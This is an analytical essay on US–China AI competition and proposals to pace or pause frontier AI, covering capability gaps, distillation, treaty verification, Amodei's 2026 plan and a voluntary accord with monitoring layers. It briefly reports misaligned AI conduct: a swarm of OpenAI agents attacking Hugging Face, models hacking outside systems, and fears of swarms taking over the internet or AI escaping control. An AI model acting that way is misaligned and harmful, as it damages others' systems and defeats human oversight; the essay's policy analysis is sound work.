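"China" can mean the government or the companies, and they have announced different goals. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, set out to make the country the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for AI devices and agents to reach a penetration rate of over 70% by 2027 and over 90% by 2030. Neither plan sets a target for superintelligence. In *China Doesn't Worry About A.I. Like We Do*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told Douthat that it is hard to call the contest a race because China and the United States want such different things from AI.

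Some Chinese developers have the same ambitions as American ones. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has said his company is aiming for AGI. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, said in September 2025 that AGI would be only a step towards superintelligence. So the first premise is true of some companies, but there is little public evidence that the Chinese state has made superintelligence a goal. This matters for negotiations because a government that isn't counting on superintelligence gives up less by restraining companies that are pursuing it.

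Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, accepts that the United States and China compete. He objects to the story that they are racing for a decisive strategic advantage, which he calls a "dangerous fiction" that could become self-fulfilling. He also co-wrote the research behind Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which traces how technology companies promoted the story in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. The investor Marc Andreessen, for example, called Chinese dominance "the single greatest risk of AI" in an essay against safety regulation. Companies that want fewer rules gain from this story, as the Air Force gained from the missile gap, which is a reason to check the story but doesn't refute it.

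People who think China is racing can point to distillation, in which Chinese companies train their models on the answers of more capable ones. According to Arbel and Tokson, Anthropic has documented campaigns by DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax that used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. Anthropic is an interested party too. Seth (2026) reported in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* that it was using such evidence to ask for tighter export controls. But even if every detail is right, a company that just wanted a cheaper product would also copy its rivals this way. Better evidence of a race for superintelligence would be a state project that took chips away from other users, or data centers far larger than China's existing products require.

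### How far behind is it?

Epoch AI, an American research institute, and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) measure the gap between US and Chinese AI in months. News outlets tend to report it as a percentage. Caixin Global (2026) gave a figure from Stanford University's AI Index, and ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) gave one from Bloomberg Intelligence. The state newspaper China Daily published another in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

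| Period or date | Reported by | Chinese models trail by |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 to December 2025 | Epoch AI | 7 months on average (range 4 to 14) |
| April 2026 | CAISI | About 8 months (DeepSeek V4 Pro) |
| April 2026 | Caixin Global | 2.7% |
| June 2026 | ChinaTechNews | 6% |
| October 2026 | China Daily | About 3% |

A small percentage difference in capability scores can mean a gap of many months. On Epoch AI's index of capabilities, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, released that September, scored 145, or about 6% less. OpenAI's o3 had already scored 147 in April, so Qwen3-Max had not quite matched a model five months older, though the scores have margins of error of several points. Estimates of the gap in months also depend on the method. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 explains that because companies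 release models at intervals, comparing a Chinese model with the nearest American one above or below it will overstate or understate the gap. He prefers to fit a smooth line to each country's progress.

The gap also varies by skill. Moonshot's Kimi K3 impressed reviewers when it came out in July 2026, but *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a report by British and American government testers, found it significantly worse at hacking than the newest frontier models. All these comparisons exclude any models that either side has not released.

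The United States has a much larger lead in computing power. In *The Race to What?*, the education writer Bauschard (2026) cites estimates that the United States has over ten times as many data centers as China, though sources define "data center" differently. Epoch AI roughly estimates that xAI used about 30 times as much computation to train Grok 4 in 2025 as Alibaba used for Qwen3-Max. Yet Grok 4 scored only two points higher on the index, so Chinese developers have made much better use of each chip, copied much of the American work, or both.

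How much Chinese developers copy from America matters more for a slowdown than how far behind they are. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, argue that people should ask how large the gap would be if the United States slowed down. They divide Chinese capabilities into a homegrown part, built on China's own chips, talent and data, and a part that comes from America through smuggled chips, distillation, spying and other channels.

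Suppose Chinese models are eight months behind and improving as fast as American ones, and half of their progress comes from American sources. If American developers stop and China can keep using those sources at the same rate, it catches up in eight months. If it loses them immediately, it needs 16. Overtaking is harder still, because distillation is of little use to a developer that already has the best model. The one-half figure is invented, and nobody has published a good estimate of the real share.

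Recent news suggests that Chinese AI developers rely considerably on American models and chips. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Z.AI missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship model, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic had become better at blocking distillation. A US rule that took effect on November 19 also restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in other countries' data centers. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses that access completely. These details come from anonymous sources, and Z.AI did release a smaller model that month, which it says matches models three or four times the size. A Chinese company could also exaggerate or play down the effect of export controls to influence US policy.

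So Chinese developers are close behind, as the second premise requires, but it's much less clear that they could overtake the United States without American chips and models. A halt that lasted years would still give them time to try.

### What a lead would be worth

Scott Alexander questions the fifth premise in Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, written before GPT-5 came out. He argues that electricity, cars and computers made Edison, Ford and Gates rich but didn't let any country rule the others, and every developed country now has all three technologies. Nuclear weapons were different because a country either had them or didn't. With most military technology, such as the stealth bomber, a country that falls behind has a slightly worse version. Alexander thinks AI is similar, so a country two years behind would have a slightly worse AI rather than none.

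His main exception is an AI that improves itself so fast that a small lead becomes overwhelming. You could go to sleep with China six months ahead, he writes, and wake up to find it has fusion power and starships. But an AI that changed that much overnight would give its makers no time to correct its faults, so he thinks they would almost certainly lose control of it. He therefore accuses some people of contradicting themselves when they dismiss the danger of losing control by saying AI is just another technology, but refuse any delay by saying the winner takes everything.

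That is a good reply to anyone who holds both views at once. It doesn't cover the cases in between, where AI improves fast enough to make a lead of a few months very valuable but slowly enough for people to keep control. Alexander doubted that AI would improve itself explosively as long as computing power was the bottleneck. By 2026 there was more reason to take these cases seriously. Amodei wrote that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and tilmanr and Schaeffer cite METR's November assessment of this effect at Anthropic as one reason to expect powerful AI sooner.

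An eight-month lead can become a much larger gap in capability if AI speeds up the leader's research, even though the follower stays eight months behind by the calendar. If AI makes that research twice as fast, the leader makes 16 months' worth of progress at the old pace by the time the follower reaches the point where the speedup began. If research becomes ten times as fast, the leader makes 80 months' worth, or more than six years.

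The 2026 evidence strengthens Alexander's exception, but by less than the tenfold case suggests. Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns, with hardware and electricity setting the limit. They also argue that knowledge leaks to competitors. OpenAI released o1, its first model to reason at length before answering, in September 2024 without explaining how it worked. DeepSeek released a similar model four months later because it now knew the approach worked. Countries have kept leads for decades in stealth aircraft and in the machines that make advanced chips, but these leads depend on factories and on manufacturing skills that are hard to copy. If AI research comes to depend mainly on how many chips a developer can run, leads could last longer than they have so far, which would currently favor the United States.

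Amodei wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would let China "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard asks him which capabilities China would lead in, by how much and for how long. He also asks whether those capabilities would work outside benchmarks, whether the other side could counter them, and whether China could deploy them on a large scale. Drones need minerals, factories and trained soldiers as well as a good model. In Bauschard's own example of a lead that would matter, China can attack American weapons and infrastructure through their software, and American systems can't stop the attacks or recover from them.

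He also accuses Amodei of assuming that a Chinese AI would stay obedient, even though Amodei's essay warns of AI escaping human control. This is unfair, because Amodei begins the sentence in question by saying that Chinese projects would run that risk too. Bauschard's question about how China would react to an overwhelming American lead is harder to answer. He cites a March 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that Chinese leaders who thought American companies were close to AGI might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort. Even so, he agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues.

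The fifth premise compares two dangers, so it needs an estimate of each, and Hegseth's statement gives neither. Suppose that slowing down would raise the chance of a Chinese lead from 10% to 40% and lower the chance of a catastrophe from 15% to 10%. The first risk rises by 30 percentage points and the second falls by 5, so slowing down is the worse choice only if a Chinese lead would be more than one sixth as bad as a catastrophe. Someone who thinks the catastrophe could be human extinction will probably put a Chinese lead well below that. But if slowing down would hardly reduce the risk of catastrophe, a person can conclude that it is the worse choice without exaggerating how bad a Chinese lead would be.

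### What inspectors could see

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty to stop AI from advancing. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as do Yudkowsky and Soares. The United States and China would lead the treaty together. It would ban training runs that used more than 10²⁴ operations, and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips outside a monitored building. The H100 is an advanced Nvidia chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

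The larger a training run is, the harder it would be to hide. The table assumes that a run lasts 100 days and that each H100 performs 10¹⁵ operations a second (about half its maximum) and needs 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling.

| Training run | Operations | H100 chips | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the treaty's limit | 10²⁴ | 120 | 0.2 megawatts |
| The size of DeepSeek-R1 | 4 × 10²⁴ | 460 | 0.6 megawatts |
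| The size of Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 58,000 | 80 megawatts |

A training run the size of Grok 4's uses as much electricity as tens of thousands of homes. It needs a large building with heavy cooling equipment, which satellites can photograph, and a power connection that a foreign intelligence service would probably notice. A run at the treaty's limit would fit in an ordinary office building, so inspectors would need to know where the chips were to catch it.

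Chips are easier to track than most goods because only a few companies can make advanced ones. Scher and colleagues propose tracking new chips from the factory. Finding the millions already sold would be harder and would require sales records, mandatory reporting, spying, surprise inspections and whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues expect China and the United States each to assume that the other is hiding chips. A count of the chips inside China would also miss any that Chinese companies rent abroad, a practice the November rule is meant to restrict.

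AI researchers are another source of evidence. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI. Governments could interview them, protect those who report violations, and notice when many of them disappear from public work, much as Peierls searched German physics journals for signs of a bomb program.

Observing what the chips are computing is much harder. From outside, a data center training a new model can look much like one answering customers' questions. Scher and colleagues would therefore begin with inspectors who have continuous physical access, and later add devices to the chips to report how the chips are being used. Mauricio Baker and colleagues, who were not involved in the treaty draft, reached a similar conclusion in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). They found that states could eventually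 check rules on large-scale AI in six largely independent ways, using security features built into chips, separate monitoring devices, and people such as whistleblowers. But they warned that engineers had not yet built or thoroughly tested many of these tools.

Better training methods are the hardest thing to observe. Scher and colleagues cite estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third each year. At the rate assumed in the table, 16 unmonitored chips would take about two years to reach the treaty's limit. After three more years of such progress, they could train an equally capable model in about four weeks. The draft therefore also bans research that would make frontier AI more powerful. This ban is the hardest part to enforce, because a few people can develop an idea without using many chips, and it comes closest to the surveillance Belrose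 feared. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the risk of authoritarian abuse but think an unchecked race would concentrate power far more.

Scher and colleagues have other doubts about their plan. The treaty would leave existing chips in place, so a country could break it openly and quickly, as Aschenbrenner feared. The members would respond first with sanctions and, if those failed, by disrupting the project in other ways, which could lead to a conflict between nuclear powers. The plan also assumes that AI will keep needing large numbers of chips. Scher and colleagues think it would work if governments adopted it soon, but that each year of delay spreads more chips and makes secret state facilities more likely.

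The fourth premise is therefore too strong as a claim about all possible breaches. A secret project on the scale of today's largest training runs would be difficult to hide from a determined rival, but nobody can promise to detect a small project that uses much better methods. Negotiators would have to decide how dangerous such a project could become before anyone noticed it, much as test ban negotiators had to decide how much a country could gain from small underground tests.

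### Would China slow down in return?

People state the third premise most confidently, but it has the least direct evidence. American companies have paused only for weeks at a time, too briefly for a Chinese response to reveal much. Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the two countries were still racing while voicing concern about the risks. But neither was being asked to continue or stop alone.

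There is some indirect evidence on each side. Fortune (2025) reported that Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing said at a Paris summit in February 2025 that Beijing wanted to help set global rules for AI, while Chinese officials criticized Western limits on access to it. A government might say this because it wants rules or because it wants export controls loosened. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey in seven countries, agreement that AI requires regulation was highest in China, Britain and the United States. But regulation can be much milder than a slowdown, and Chinese leaders don't answer to voters.

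Even if China's leaders fear superintelligence, they also have a reason to refuse a freeze at current levels, because it would keep the United States ahead. They could easily see an American offer as an attempt to protect that lead, as Sakharov thought Stalin would have done. A government can also sign an agreement and cheat, as the Soviet Union did with its biological weapons program.

The premise may become true because Americans act on it. Arbel and Tokson describe a spiral like the arms build-up in Merton's example, in which each country's investment gives the other fresh evidence of a race. Talk of a race could also reduce public support for rules at home. An experiment could test this by telling a random half of respondents that China is racing, then asking everyone the same questions about regulation. The seven-country survey's experiment varied the design of the rules instead, so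 it doesn't test this.

Of the five premises, the second has the most support, if it means only that Chinese developers are months behind. The first is true of some companies but unproven for the state. The fourth is probably false for the largest projects and unresolved for small ones. The fifth depends on how likely and how bad each danger is, and people who cite China rarely estimate either.

Waiting to see whether Chinese companies slow down would be a poor test of the third. If their releases become less frequent in early 2027, the likely explanation is that they have fewer chips and less to copy, rather than goodwill. And if China carried on during a six-week American delay that nobody had asked it to match, that would not show that it will never slow down.

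A better test would be for the United States to propose an inspected suspension of large training runs like the one Bostrom described, lasting six months from a date when both countries were ready. If either side refused or broke the terms, the other could resume at once. To address the worry about a permanent American lead, the offer could include access to some chips for approved uses, or a review date after which the limits would lapse unless both countries renewed them. Scher and colleagues also favor starting with small steps that build confidence.

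Making China an offer would be informative even if it refused. Suppose an American official sees a 20% chance that China would accept a fair deal. A willing government would respond with detailed terms of its own 60% of the time, and an unwilling one would do so 15% of the time to look reasonable. If detailed terms arrive, the chance that China is willing rises to 50%. If they don't, it falls to about 11%. These numbers are invented, but the official could write down real estimates before making the offer, along with the replies that would count as a yes.

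## The 2026 proposal to pace AI development

On September 12, 2026, eleven days before Xi Jinping arrived in Washington for a state visit, Dario Amodei published an essay calling for AI development to slow down. The proposal came from the head of a leading developer, whereas the 2023 letter had come from a nonprofit. The American president and the Chinese government both responded within two days.

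### What Amodei asked for

Amodei gave two reasons for pacing AI development. The first was that AI had begun to help build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement, and he feared that it could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control the results. The second was the attack on Hugging Face by a swarm of OpenAI's agents. It did little damage, but he worried that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

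He called his remedy "pacing" and said that it did not mean a halt. Companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used the time well. His plan had three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside experts roughly the access an employee has, so that they can check its training methods and safety promises as well as its finished models. Banking regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks in a similar way.
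2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Some of this is legally difficult and needs government support.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can check compliance.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step regardless of what other companies did. The other two steps involve coordinated restraint. Amodei did not insist on taking the steps strictly in order.

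Amodei also wanted to keep China behind in AI. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, quotes him asking Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China." He also asked for a crackdown on smuggling and on Chinese companies' remote use of data centers abroad.

### The reply from Washington

Several of Amodei's rivals supported him, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, according to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026). Garekar also reports that Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft indicated agreement. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells the chips that AI companies train their models on, has dismissed the risks as overblown.

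President Trump rejected the idea. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he told reporters, adding that America was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way. The next day he called the executives' concerns "a hoax" and asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. The executives might have called for it because they believe the danger is real, or because they expect the rules to hurt their competitors more.

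Trump's best-known remark about China was less specific than people often suggest. In the post, which Chitwood (2026) reproduces in *Trump Pours Cold Water on AI Slowdown*, Trump attacked Amodei by name and said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He then described a "conspiracy" against AI and data centers and wrote that "the only one that is happy about it is China." He was accusing a broad set of opponents, including people who object to data centers, and did not explicitly say that a slowdown would please only China.

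David Sacks, who had been Trump's AI czar, suspected regulatory capture, with established companies wanting rules that would hinder newer ones. He also told the companies that if their unreleased models frightened them, they should slow down and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission." That reply didn't address Amodei's proposal, which was for limits that would also bind his competitors, not for permission to hold back alone. Sacks was right that a company can take some steps without waiting for others, and Anthropic took several in November.

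Sacks added that the companies' motives were not purely altruistic, because they could owe enormous damages if their products enabled a major cyberattack. This is probably true, but self-interest makes their support for a slowdown more believable.

### The reply from Beijing

China's foreign ministry responded on September 14. Its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said that fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" served no one's interest, and called for open and inclusive development of AI (Xinhua, *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance*, 2026).

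Other official responses were harsher. In remarks that Stan quotes, the commerce ministry called Amodei's essay "further proof" of an American drive for "technological hegemony." ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that the state newspaper Global Times said the essay was full of provisions for containing China and called it a "Cold War playbook" for AI. Xiang Ligang, one of three Chinese researchers the newspaper consulted, complained that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while trying to slow China down. Another, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.

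The official complaint was about who would gain from the plan, and it included no claim that AI was safe. The head of China's Ministry of State Security had recently called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks.

### One plan, two opposite readings

Trump thought that a campaign against AI would help China, and Beijing thought that Amodei's plan would hold China back. They can't both be right about the overall effect on who is ahead, but each can be right about part of the plan, because limits on American companies would narrow the gap between the two countries and limits on China's chips would widen it.

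Suppose American developers are eight months ahead, and pacing slows them by a third for a year. They lose four months of progress. The table gives the new lead in months of progress at the old pace.

| Chinese developers | American lead after a year |
|---|---|
| Carry on at full speed | 4 months |
| Also slow by a third | 8 months |
| Slow by half | 10 months |

American opponents of a slowdown fear the outcome in the first row, while Beijing suspects the one in the last row. The outcome depends on how much Chinese progress relies on American chips and models.

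The chip controls are good evidence for Beijing's reading. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would buy time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI." In November he again paired talks with China with "holding the line on export controls." A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that China was being asked to accept limits and stay in second place. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will never sign a deal that keeps it there permanently.

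The chip controls also matter more to Amodei's plan than their place beside the three steps suggests. He wants an extra year or two, but by his own estimate American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Unless something also slowed China, most or all of that lead would be gone before the extra time ran out. Until there is an agreement, the chip controls have to slow China. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) makes the most optimistic American case. It argues that pacing is safe because the United States has about nine times China's computing power for AI, and that this advantage will count for more as AI does more of the research. One objection it considers is that export controls might fail. Pacing therefore looks like containment to Beijing, because the plan looks safe to Washington only with that advantage in place.

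Containment explains only part of the plan. The United States already restricted chip sales, and a company that only wanted to hold China back could have asked for tighter restrictions and left American developers alone. Amodei proposed slowing those developers, which China should welcome. The commerce ministry also treated Amodei's essay as evidence of American policy while the American president was calling his warnings a hoax. The ministry did have a point about chips, where the essay matched government policy.

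Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation would look like if the United States wants China's help with safety while restricting its access to computing power. One possible answer is to bargain with the restrictions. Salib thinks the United States should be ready to threaten "throttling" to get a mutual deal. That threat works only if China can avoid the penalty by agreeing. Amodei would keep the controls in place during the talks, and he has not said what China could do to have them lifted.

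### A hotline and a voluntary accord

By the end of Xi's visit, which began on September 23, the U.S. and China had agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round due in November, and to open a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) confirmed both points from the Chinese side. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. The White House announced that both countries would call AI "super intelligence," Trump's preferred term, but Xinhua continued to call it artificial intelligence.

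CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported no major breakthroughs at the summit but quoted analysts who valued the working groups the summit created. Xi said AI must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), while Trump had repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI threatened humanity.

On September 29 Trump and the heads or senior executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control they accepted for frontier models:

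- controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking into other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent auditor or evaluator from outside the company;
- a committee of independent board members that receives reports from all of them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord created no legal requirements, though it acknowledged that laws might eventually make sense. Trump called it "morally binding." Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called it only "a start," while Sacks said Trump's leadership had gotten the companies to accept responsibility.

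The third layer resembles Amodei's first step, but it doesn't require that outside auditors have the same access as employees. The accord also relies heavily on companies listening to their own staff. On the day the companies signed it, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. None of the four layers limits how fast anyone may develop AI.

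These events were a small test of the claim that proposals to slow AI can't achieve anything.

| Prediction | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Competing AI companies will never back a slower pace | Several of their leaders said they agreed with Amodei | Weakened, as far as words go |
| China will not discuss AI risks with the United States | It agreed to a dialogue and an incident channel | Weakened |
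| This White House will ask nothing of AI companies | It obtained voluntary promises on safety | Partly weakened |
| Companies will not accept a common limit on speed | The accord contains no such limit | Untested |
| China will not slow down in return for American restraint | The summit set no limits on either side | Untested |
| Nobody could verify an agreement | There was no limit on AI development to verify | Untested |

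The incident channel is weak evidence on the most important of these, whether China would accept a slowdown. Suppose an American official had put the chance of that at 20%. A government open to a slowdown would probably want a channel for emergencies, say with a 90% chance. A government determined to race might also want one, say with a 70% chance, since an accident could hurt it too. After the summit, the official should raise the 20% estimate to only about 24%. The November round would provide better evidence if it produced a proposal that required a sacrifice from one of the governments.

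### Sixty days, fourteen days, six weeks

Amodei's second essay, published on November 30, turned the plan into an outline for American law. The outline had five parts: risk assessments, mandatory testing, embedded evaluators, a limit on the speed of recursive self-improvement, and broader powers to pace frontier AI development. By then Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators.

The speed limit is the most original part. When a company finished a model much more capable than the last, it would have to wait before using that model to improve future ones. Amodei suggested an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could lengthen substantially.

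A waiting period slows AI by less than its own length, because research continues with the older model in the meantime. Suppose a new model makes research *k* times as fast, and the developer waits *w* days before using it for that purpose. The next model then arrives later by

w × (1 − 1/k)

If the new model doubles the speed of research, a 60-day wait delays its successor by 30 days. If it speeds up research by only a fifth, the delay is ten days. The rule therefore has little effect while AI contributes little to research, but the effect grows as AI takes over, and the delays add up from one generation to the next.

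Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It also delayed its next pretraining run, the long first stage of training a model, by at least six weeks. Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project used a model of AI progress to estimate how much time each measure would gain.

| Measure | Median estimate of the delay |
|---|---|
| 60–90 day waiting period | About 2 months until AI can fully automate AI research, and 3.5–5 months until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
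| 14-day waiting period | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks |
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2–3 days until AI has dangerous capabilities |

The first estimate assumes, generously, that the rule takes effect in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. The second assumes that the 14-day wait stays in force throughout AI's takeoff. The six-week delay gains so little because Anthropic's other research continues, and the company can apply what it learns to the run when the run starts. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates that delay, and stresses that the estimates for the longer waiting period are highly uncertain.

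By these figures, Amodei's measures fall well short of the year or two he asked for in September. If the delay grew in proportion to the wait, it would take a waiting period of around 200 days to delay by a year the point when AI can do most white-collar work. An agency with the powers he describes could impose a wait that long, but he did not propose one. The November measures make more sense as practice, because a company that has never waited to use its best model learns from a 14-day trial what it loses by waiting and which staff try to get around the wait.

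Lifland supports the risk assessments, tests and embedded evaluators. His main disagreement with Amodei about the law is over how to decide when a company must hold back. Amodei would let the government block models that pose an unacceptable risk, under a process designed to avoid arbitrary judgments. Lifland also wants the government to have this power, but doubts that anyone can avoid contested judgments while the science of measuring risk is so poor. He would rely more on a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research. An inspector can measure computing power without having to decide whether a model is safe.

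### "Infeasible and undesirable"

Amodei wrote in November that pausing AI was "both infeasible and undesirable." He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. The last two are reasons to think a pause is undesirable. The first is a reason for one country not to pause alone, but if every country kept to a pause, no authoritarian state would build AI first. None of the three shows that a joint pause is infeasible.

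In December his position seemed to shift slightly. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* reports that he thought a temporary halt could be worth considering if other major countries joined. But he questioned whether such an agreement could last, and preferred a mix of national regulation, controls on chip exports and limits on distillation.

Asking whether a halt could last is more useful than asking whether one is feasible in general, because history offers some evidence on the first question. The nuclear testing moratorium of 1958 had no treaty and no inspectors, and it held for almost three years among the countries that joined it. An AI halt that lasted as long would give more time than Amodei says he needs. However, the Soviet Union prepared its tests in secret and resumed first, and a country that did the same with AI might gain more than it could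 from a head start in nuclear testing.

### Pausing first, then negotiating

The AI Futures Project would reverse Amodei's order. Lifland argues that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He doubts anyone is within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with help from AI. He therefore does not expect America's lead to provide enough time.

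Much of his dispute with Amodei is therefore about how long safety research will take. If it takes two years, chip controls and a modest domestic slowdown might provide most of that time. If it takes ten, only an agreement can provide enough, and a policy that makes Beijing less willing to sign one could lose more time than it gains.

If the United States pauses first, China has less reason to make concessions in return for a pause. Lifland would presumably answer that the pause is temporary, so the threat to resume still gives the United States some leverage. Kennedy's conditional halt to atmospheric testing in 1963 was a similar move, but Khrushchev had already agreed to talks, and any Soviet test in the atmosphere would have been obvious at once. China could not easily see whether American companies had stopped their research. After 1969 Soviet officials kept insisting that America had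 secretly kept its biological weapons program, and Chinese officials might be just as suspicious of a pause they could not easily verify. Embedded evaluators could make the pause more believable, especially if some came from countries that Beijing trusted.

### Testing the four positions

The same four questions apply to each of these positions: what would count as evidence against it, whether acting on it makes its premise true, whether it reaches the same conclusion from opposite facts, and whether it would have ruled out agreements that worked.

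Trump has named no evidence that would change his mind. "The robots are not going to be taking over the world," he said, and he treated the companies' warnings as a hoax. If the industry's silence means there is no danger and its warnings are a trick, nothing it says could count as evidence of danger. His government has been more flexible than his statements suggest. In June 2026, Garekar reports, it banned two Anthropic models for a couple of weeks because it feared a specific danger, that people could get around their safeguards against hacking.

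His premise that winning AI decides everything is also partly self-fulfilling, because other governments have to plan for what an American president says he will do. It supports hurrying whether a country is ahead and must stay there or is behind and must catch up. That reasoning would be sound in a prisoner's dilemma, but he has not argued that AI is one, and the danger of an accident could make it a different game. The same premise about nuclear weapons would have implied that Kennedy should keep testing in the atmosphere while he was ahead.

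Beijing's objection comes closer to having a clear remedy. If the problem is that Amodei wants both cooperation and containment, an offer to ease the chip controls in exchange for verified limits would address it. But no official has said so, and the commerce ministry's phrase "further proof" is a bad sign. If the ministry sees hegemony both when America races and when an American proposes to slow down, it could interpret any American action that way. The September essay was not a clean test of this because it did call for containment. A clean test would be a proposal for mutual limits without new restrictions on China.

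If Beijing refuses to discuss limits because Washington wants to contain it, it will also give Americans who favor tighter controls a better argument for them, and so could help bring about the containment it objects to. Khrushchev would not have signed the 1963 treaty if he had refused to deal with a rival that was trying to contain his country. China doesn't seem to rule out such dealings either, since it agreed to the dialogue less than two weeks after denouncing the essay.

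Amodei put a date on his warning about swarms, so it should be possible to judge it by September 2027. Because he predicted an ability rather than an attack, a year without an attack would not refute him, but tests on isolated networks could show whether swarms were close to having that ability. His claim about China is harder to test. Bauschard calls the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated," and Amodei has not said how small a lead would be harmless.

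He is also unusually able to make a pause infeasible by calling it infeasible, because legislators who hear this from the most prominent advocate of slowing down will probably conclude that nobody serious wants one. His demand for chip controls could likewise make his third step fail, and he could then take the failure as confirmation that only the controls work. He does fairly well on the fourth question, because he supports negotiation and says that the difficulty of checking compliance should be taken seriously but is not a reason to give up. But when he doubts that a halt would last, he should say how long it would need to last. Without that minimum, the same doubt would have ruled out the 1958 moratorium, which was useful even though it was not permanent.

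The AI Futures Project's conclusions depend on the facts. If China agrees to a deal, the slowdown continues, and if China refuses and races, America resumes development. But the project's overall goal is to prevent dangerous AI until people know "with high confidence" how to build it safely, and a very cautious person could always ask for more confidence. The project would strengthen its case by specifying which results would justify that confidence.

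### Could anyone observe the condition for resuming?

Lifland would resume if two very different conditions were both met: the negotiations failed, and the Chinese government seemed "determined to race to superintelligence come what may."

Failed negotiations are easy to recognize if someone sets a deadline, but without one, neither side has to admit failure. The test ban talks lasted five years, and in the spring of 1961 an observer could have argued equally well that they had failed or that they were close to an agreement.

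It is nearly impossible to prove that China is determined to race "come what may", because even if it had rejected every offer so far, it might accept the next one. Its actions wouldn't settle its intentions either, since a government that hoped for a deal would probably keep building data centers until it had one, just as a government determined to race would. Inspectors could look inside those data centers, but a refusal to admit them wouldn't be proof. Khrushchev rejected inspectors for years and then signed a treaty that didn't need them. An advocate of the pause could therefore always ask for one more round of talks, and an opponent could announce on the first day that China's intentions were already clear.

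The United States could also run out of time for a pause while people argued about it. Suppose it starts eight months ahead of Chinese developers and wants to stay at least three months ahead. The pause can last five months if they continue at full speed, or ten if they lose their American sources and move at half speed.

A workable version would depend on a condition anyone could check instead of on China's intentions. The US government could publish an offer with limits and inspections for both countries, say what it would do about chips, and announce that the pause would end on a fixed date unless China had signed or both sides agreed to extend it. China could still stall until the deadline and use the months to catch up, so the date would have to reflect how much of its lead the United States was willing to lose to find out whether China would sign.
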